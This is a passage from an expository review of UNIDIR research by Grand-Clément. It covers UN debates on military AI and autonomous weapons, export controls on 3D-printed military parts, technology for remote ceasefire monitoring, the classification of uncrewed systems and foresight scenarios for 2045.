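REAIM held its third summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 80 states attending signed its recommendations, as Ermert reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Kenya has since announced a fourth summit, in Nairobi in April 2027.

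The exchanges of 15 to 17 June 2026 were the first UN gathering on the subject, according to Klare. Many participants warned that faster decisions leave less time for informed human judgement. Participants discussed measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary exchanges of information. They reached no consensus, but largely agreed that more talks would be useful. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure, and the United States did not attend.

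Vestner and Cleobury (2026) report in *AI in the Military Domain*, an article first published on Just Security, that most states favoured a new UN process and many preferred an open-ended working group, which any member state can join. China supported a new process, while Russia would accept one only if it worked by consensus and included all the big powers. The United States had argued that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty.

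Klare describes the use of AI for targeting, advice to commanders and nuclear command. His short account leaves out logistics and training, which Grand-Clément also wanted states to discuss. The debate has expanded to tasks that come before the use of weapons, but mainly to those closely linked to an attack.

### Does the wider agenda distract from autonomous weapons?

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty, and a wider agenda could take time and attention away from those talks. Even Grand-Clément's co-authors Afina and Persi Paoli, in *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (2025), described efforts to govern military AI as "mushrooming".

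Vestner and Cleobury support a new UN process but raise a similar objection. They warn that many overlapping processes are unlikely to help states agree on anything like a binding instrument. States of all sizes already struggle to take part properly in UN working groups on subjects such as cyber operations and outer space. Timing was also a problem in 2026, because the General Assembly's disarmament committee met in October, a month before the conference that would decide the future of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS. States could start a new process without knowing what would happen to the GGE, or wait and lose momentum.

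Persi Paoli and colleagues reply that general principles for military AI would limit "scope creep" by letting the specialist forums concentrate on their own subjects. States could still negotiate binding rules on particular uses, including autonomous weapons.

Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty on autonomous weapons as well as rules for other military AI, even though it might seem to have the most to lose from a wider agenda. It points out that a system which suggests targets could become an autonomous weapon if someone connected it to an armed platform. This is a better reply than the one about scope creep because it gives a reason why rules for weapons alone might fail. However, it applies only to tasks close to targeting, so it doesn't support including logistics or training.

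So far the wider talks have not stopped the narrower ones. On the day it adopted resolution 80/58, the Assembly also adopted a resolution on LAWS, by 164 votes to 6. Bruun and colleagues report that the Assembly used it to call on states to work towards completing the GGE's set of elements for an instrument, with a view to future negotiations. The GGE's mandate for 2024 to 2026 left open whether that instrument would be legally binding. It is harder to tell whether the wider agenda has slowed this work, since the GGE needs consensus and major military powers already resist binding rules. For a small delegation, a second process still means more meetings for the same few diplomats, and the UN training programmes in the road map could improve their knowledge but would not free up their time.

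## Research on conventional arms, uncrewed systems and peace monitoring

Military AI is only one of Grand-Clément's subjects at UNIDIR. She has also published on 3D printing, drones, ceasefires and possible futures, and AI appears in those publications as one component among several. Her work covers drones both as weapons that export controls struggle to keep up with and as a way for observers to watch front lines they cannot safely visit.

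### 3D printing and export controls

Controls on conventional arms depend heavily on borders. A government can keep a missile part from a buyer by refusing an export licence and having customs stop the crate. Additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, weakens this kind of control because a printer builds an object from a digital file, which anyone can email. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen (2026) examine what this means for arms control in their primer *Additive Manufacturing of Conventional Military Equipment*. UNIDIR published it in May 2026 under its EU-funded Science and Technology Watchtower project. Sunniva Selmer Reinertsen had been a graduate researcher in the Conventional Weapons Programme.

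Grand-Clément and Reinertsen reviewed the literature, interviewed 13 experts between November 2025 and February 2026, and drew on a meeting that UNIDIR held that February. The interviewees included academics, people from printing and defence companies, and an export control specialist. None of those named is listed as a serving officer, a limitation because nobody outside the armed forces seems to know how much they print. The researchers point out that public sources describe what the technology can make but give no data on how widely armed forces use it. Grand-Clément had made the same distinction between feasibility and adoption in her report on military AI.

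Armed forces are interested in 3D printing mostly for repairs. A unit can print a spare part near where it needs it, even if the original manufacturer no longer exists, and interviewees said the wait could fall from months to days. Printing also makes prototyping faster and allows lighter parts, which aircraft designers value.

But the quality of printed parts varies with the machine, the material and the process, so hidden defects are more likely and parts are harder to certify. Manufacturers may refuse to share their design files, skilled designers are scarce, and printing is too slow for mass production. Armed forces tolerate these drawbacks more readily in wartime, or when nobody is on board. The United States, for example, has relaxed its requirements for printed drone components.

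Grand-Clément and Reinertsen conclude that armed forces print parts rather than entire weapon systems, though their survey notes that manufacturers can print whole drones and briefly covers firearms in a passage on illicit use. Criminals and armed groups have printed both, a problem the primer mostly leaves aside to concentrate on states. The shortage of skills now slows misuse as well as legitimate work, but it may not last. According to UNIDIR (2026), participants at the February meeting observed that AI was lowering the skill barriers in materials, machines and software.

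No existing agreement covers the whole problem. In the table, "dual-use" goods are those with both civilian and military uses.

| Agreement | Members | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods | 42 states | Some high-end printers, metal powders and related technical data | Members have failed to agree on some updates, and the guidance on digital transfers is not binding |
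| Missile Technology Control Regime | 35 states | Equipment "specially designed" to make listed items, which could include printers | No mention of 3D printing and no public guidance on digital transfers |
| EU Dual-Use Regulation | EU members | Metal printing equipment, materials and technical data | Its list now differs from Wassenaar's, so companies face inconsistent rules |
| UN Programme of Action on small arms | All UN members | Control over the production of small arms | Only politically binding, with no mention of 3D printing |
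| Arms Trade Treaty | 118 states | International transfers of weapons, parts and ammunition | Leaves out manufacture and digital transfers |

Intangible technology transfers, in which technical data or know-how moves without physical goods, are the hardest to control. A company can break the rules by sending a file to a foreign supplier in the ordinary course of business, and states disagree about whether storing a file on a cloud server counts as a transfer. A government under a UN embargo could also 3D-print items domestically that it is barred from importing. Cheaper printers fall below the thresholds of the control lists because regulators do not want to burden civilian industry.

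Grand-Clément and Reinertsen suggest that members of the Arms Trade Treaty discuss digital transfers, since far more states belong to it than to the export control regimes. They do not call for a new treaty, but they want common guidance on files, training for small firms that are new to defence work, and records of who received which file and when. Regulators could build on the more than 80 technical standards that already exist for 3D printing.

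Grand-Clément and Reinertsen's most useful proposal is for risk profiles, which would tie the strictness of control to what a part does and what would happen if it failed or someone misused it. That makes more sense than treating every printer alike. They acknowledge that regulators cannot always establish a user's intent. The profiles would work best for companies that already apply for licences, because people trying to evade the rules would hide their intent.

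### Watching a ceasefire from a distance

Grand-Clément's *Exploring the Use of Technology for Remote Ceasefire Monitoring and Verification* (2022) examines how technology can help monitor a ceasefire when observers cannot reach the places they are supposed to watch. Conditions in Syria were too dangerous for observers in 2016, and in Ukraine, observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) were at one point unable to leave their base.

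Ceasefire monitoring means observing whether the parties are keeping to the terms. Verification goes further and involves investigating an incident to decide whether it broke the agreement. About 70% of ceasefires provide for neither, although research that Grand-Clément cites found that monitored ones last longer. Monitoring may not be the only reason, because parties that really intend to stop fighting are probably more willing to accept monitors.

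She reviewed more than 60 agreements from 2000 to 2021 and found nine areas that monitors commonly check. These include weapons and troop movements, the treatment of civilians, the release of prisoners and the spread of propaganda. She also studied four missions in detail, in Ukraine, Mali, Cyprus and the Central African Republic. She interviewed 46 people and tested her findings at a workshop with 15 experts. Her military AI report drew on a much narrower base of evidence.

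She then rated how well various technologies suit each area. She lists 18 in all, of which 15 collect data, two analyse it and one covers communications. These are some of the main ones for collecting data:

| Technology | What it can help to establish | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Whether equipment has moved or infrastructure has changed | Cloud, trees, and passes at times the parties can predict |
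| Cameras | Activity at hotspots or in a buffer zone | Narrow view, bad weather and gunfire |
| Acoustic sensors | Where gunfire or shelling came from | They pick up every sound and need constant power and trained analysts |
| Radar | Movement in the air, on land or at sea, even at night or in fog | Needs a clear line of sight and a specialist to interpret it |
| Drones with cameras | Activity in areas that are hard to reach | The parties may take them for weapons |
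| Automated collection from news and social media | Hate speech and propaganda | Dialect, slang and unequal internet access |

None of these suits all nine areas. They work better for large, public events, such as the movement of tanks, than for small or private ones. Sexual violence, which more and more agreements prohibit, is especially hard to detect from a distance. Machines are also less suited to verification than to monitoring. A sensor may record an explosion, but people have to find out who caused it and whether the agreement prohibited it. When she wrote, missions had made little use of AI and left most analysis to people. She describes one project by the International Committee of the Red Cross that used AI to search thermal images from drones for signs of landmines.

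The second half of the study is about whether a mission should use a technology at all. Grand-Clément sets out 12 considerations, with questions under each, on whether the technology suits the conflict, whether the mission can operate it, and how to govern the data. In Myanmar's Kachin state, organisers considered giving civilian monitors mobile phones so they could report faster. An assessment found that poor data security and limited digital skills would put the monitors in greater danger, and the organisers dropped the idea.

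In Ukraine, the OSCE painted its drones distinctively and fitted them with transponders because the parties to the conflict also used drones as weapons. People still targeted the OSCE drones. Replacing human observers with equipment could make interference more likely, since shooting at a machine may carry less moral weight than shooting at a person. Grand-Clément also does not expect technology to be reliably cheaper, because missions still have to pay operators and analysts and replace equipment the parties destroy.

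Grand-Clément concludes that monitoring a ceasefire entirely by machine is technically feasible but unwise, because human monitors build trust, calm disputes and reassure residents. The parties also have to agree to a technology before a mission uses it, and they may withdraw their trust if it collects more than the mandate allows. Agreeing on the equipment can also give enemies something practical to talk about. But her study excludes how and when mediators should raise the subject in negotiations. This is a serious omission, because a mission cannot use even excellent sensors without the parties' consent.

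Grand-Clément summarised the study a month after its launch in *What role can technology play in enabling remote ceasefire monitoring and verification?* (2022), written for the Center for International Peace Operations (ZIF) in Berlin. She added that the UN mission in Mali monitored radio transmissions for hate speech and used radar and drones. She also thought that most of her questions would apply to peace operations in general.

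In the study, Grand-Clément described prototype infrasound sensors, which detect sound too low for people to hear and could register explosions 25 to 40 kilometres away. She found no ceasefire mission that had used them, or seismic sensors, which detect vibrations in the ground. In *Widening the ceasefire toolkit*, Egeland and Dando (2025) have since argued for geophysical monitoring of this sort in Ukraine, and they expect any future mission there to combine several kinds of remote sensing.

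### Uncrewed systems and outdated categories

Classifying drones is a problem for arms control. Grand-Clément and Theò Bajon wrote three short introductions for diplomats, *Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, *Uncrewed Ground Systems* and *Uncrewed Maritime Systems*, with Bajon as first author of the maritime one. UNIDIR (2023) dates all three to 2022. Grand-Clément then compared the three types alone in *Uncrewed Aerial, Ground, and Maritime Systems* (2023). The expert interviews for this work ended in February 2022, the month Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so they could not cover the drone warfare that followed.

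An uncrewed system is a vehicle with nobody on board and the equipment that controls it. It is not necessarily an autonomous weapon, because a remote pilot may choose the target and fire, or the vehicle may navigate by itself but carry only a camera. In these publications, Grand-Clément uses "autonomy" only for AI that steers a vehicle or identifies objects, not for autonomy in the use of weapons.

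This separates the debate about uncrewed systems from the one about autonomous weapons, but the technology connects them. Opponents often stop a drone by jamming its radio link to the operator or its satellite navigation. As Grand-Clément and Bajon explain, jamming gives developers a reason to build drones that can navigate on their own. A drone that has lost contact with its operator can still attack only if it also selects the target itself, so demand for autonomous navigation may lead to demand for autonomous weapons. Grand-Clément intended the publications partly for the UN group on lethal autonomous weapons systems, and they would have been more useful to it if they had covered this connection.

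Grand-Clément considered uncrewed aerial systems the greatest threat to international security because they were the most common and accessible. Maritime systems were a growing concern, and ground vehicles were the least developed. All three types can spread to armed groups, and both states and armed groups can fit weapons to civilian models. She also reported the argument that governments may use force more readily when they don't have to risk a pilot or crew.

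The controls she discusses depend on technical thresholds and fixed categories. Export rules use performance to separate military drones from civilian ones, but civilian drones keep improving, and some now count as dual-use goods. The UN Register of Conventional Arms, through which states report arms transfers and purchases, sorts aircraft partly by type of wing. Engineers are developing vehicles that can both fly and travel on land or under water, and as components shrink, size no longer indicates power. Grand-Clément recommends classifying systems by what they can do. This would stay useful longer than categories based on shape, but states would have to agree on how to measure capability, which manufacturers can change with new software or a different payload.

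In February 2025, Anabel García García, Grand-Clément and Paul Holtom published *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare*, a study of uncrewed maritime systems. They identified 60 programmes for these systems in 17 countries between 2019 and 2024, according to the summary in UNIDIR's *Science and technology*. They also counted more than 40 attacks, with a notable increase from 2023. This supports Grand-Clément's earlier view that the maritime threat was growing. Most of these systems fall outside the Register's categories, so a state can acquire armed sea drones without reporting them.

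García García and her colleagues offered four options to the governmental experts reviewing the Register in 2024 and 2025. Better categories would close only part of the gap, however, because few states report the weapons they buy from their own industries. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen later noted this underreporting and expect wider use of 3D printing to make it worse.

### Foresight and the world in 2045

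In her foresight work for UNIDIR's Futures Lab, Grand-Clément specialises in horizon scanning, scenarios and serious games. Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of change. Scenarios coherently describe different ways the world could develop, and people use them to test their plans. In a serious game, players make decisions as invented events unfold. For example, UN Global Pulse offers one that takes teams through plausible events before, during and after an election.

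Grand-Clément led her largest published exercise with Giacomo Persi Paoli, and Harry Deng was the third member of the team. They used scenarios to examine what might threaten international security in 2045, the UN's hundredth year, and what could be done now through arms control and disarmament. They timed the exercise to help states prepare for the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024.

Grand-Clément (2024), in *International Security in 2045*, a report on the method, explains how the team built the scenarios in six steps:

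1. They formed a group of 15 core experts and seven occasional ones, in fields including health, economics and climate as well as disarmament.
2. They listed 73 factors that could shape the world, such as attitudes to multilateralism, access to nuclear technology and the role of humans in conflict as AI and uncrewed systems spread. They worded each neutrally, writing "social cohesion" and not "low social cohesion".
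3. The group chose a shorter list of factors.
4. They described several ways in which each of these could develop by 2045.
5. They assessed which of these developments were consistent with one another.
6. With the help of software, they grouped the consistent ones into five clusters and wrote a scenario for each.

The scenarios are called *War and Peace*, *Waiting for Godot*, *Paradise Lost*, *Fragmented Fault Lines* and *A Modern Utopia*. Grand-Clément presents them as tools for discussion, not predictions, so they cannot be checked against events as her forecasts of military AI up to 2035 can. Their value depends on whether they lead officials to consider dangers they would otherwise have missed.

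The scenarios also depend on who took part, and Grand-Clément acknowledges that different experts would probably have produced different ones. Of the 22 experts, 13 came from the UN's Western European and Others Group, as did the project team, while only one came from Africa and one from Latin America and the Caribbean. She published the working material so that others could repeat the exercise, and doing so would be a good way to address this limitation.

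The team then discussed the scenarios in workshops and interviewed experts about points that came up. The main report, which UNIDIR launched in January 2024, lists possible actions to reduce the dangers. UNIDIR's *International Security in 2045* calls them "pathways for action" and says they are not recommendations. UNIDIR and the UN's disarmament office later turned three of the five scenarios into a video, which they launched during the public events linked to the Summit of the Future.
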